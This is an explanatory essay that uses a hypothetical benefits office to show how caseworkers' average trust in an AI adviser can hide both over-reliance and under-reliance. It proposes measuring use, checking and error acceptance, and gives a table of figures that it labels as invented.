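A hypothetical benefits office introduces an AI adviser to recommend whether claimants are eligible for a payment. After three months, managers survey two teams of 25 caseworkers and find that both rate their trust in the adviser at 4 out of 7 on average. This average does not by itself show that both teams have a sensible, moderate attitude.

The office should also record four numbers:

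- **Use:** the share of live claims on which a caseworker opens the AI's advice.
- **Checking:** the share of opened recommendations for which she looks at the relevant rule or the claimant's documents before deciding.
- **Acceptance of wrong output:** how often she follows the advice when it is wrong.
- **Rejection of right output:** how often she overrules the advice when it is right.

The office can use software logs to measure how often caseworkers use the adviser and check its advice. To measure whether they are right to accept or reject that advice, the office has to know the correct answers. It could give each caseworker 20 old claims that auditors have settled, with wrong advice on four of them. Everyone would see the advice on these claims, so that the results include people who normally avoid the adviser. The office should tell staff that practice claims exist and make sure that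 none of the decisions reaches a real claimant.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports a laboratory study that used a similar method. The researchers planted false information in a chatbot's answers, logged what people did and measured how much the false information influenced their finished work. The study had 77 participants, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, and those who relied on the chatbot too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and not read the task properly.

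The benefits office might get results like these (all the figures are invented):

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Use | 98% | 40% |
| Checking | 10% | 15% |
| Acceptance of wrong output | 85% | 35% |
| Rejection of right output | 2.5% | 30% |

Team A opens nearly every recommendation and accepts most of the wrong ones. Team B ignores the adviser on most claims and overrules nearly a third of the correct advice it does see. Each claimant is either eligible or not, so overruling correct advice always produces a wrong decision. If the adviser were wrong on 5 percent of live claims and both teams behaved as they did in practice, Team A would wrongly decide about 7 of every 100 claims on which it saw the advice, and Team B about 30.

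A campaign to build trust might help Team B but would probably make Team A worse, and a stern warning might do the reverse. Team A needs time to check the advice and perhaps a box for written reasons, while Team B needs a link to the relevant rule so that caseworkers can see when the advice is right. A single team could also have both problems if half its members rated their trust at 6 and the other half at 2, and the average would not show this. A trust survey might not show whether a remedy had worked, either. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which features of a task changed how much people relied on AI without changing how much they said they trusted it.

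To learn about anxious users in particular, the office could ask staff about their AI anxiety before the launch and compare the four numbers for more and less anxious caseworkers. Fifty people are too few for a firm answer, but several offices could pool their results and introduce each remedy in a randomly chosen half of their teams first. Managers should see only team totals, because four wrong recommendations are far too few to judge one caseworker, and staff who thought the practice claims could count against them would have a new reason to be anxious.
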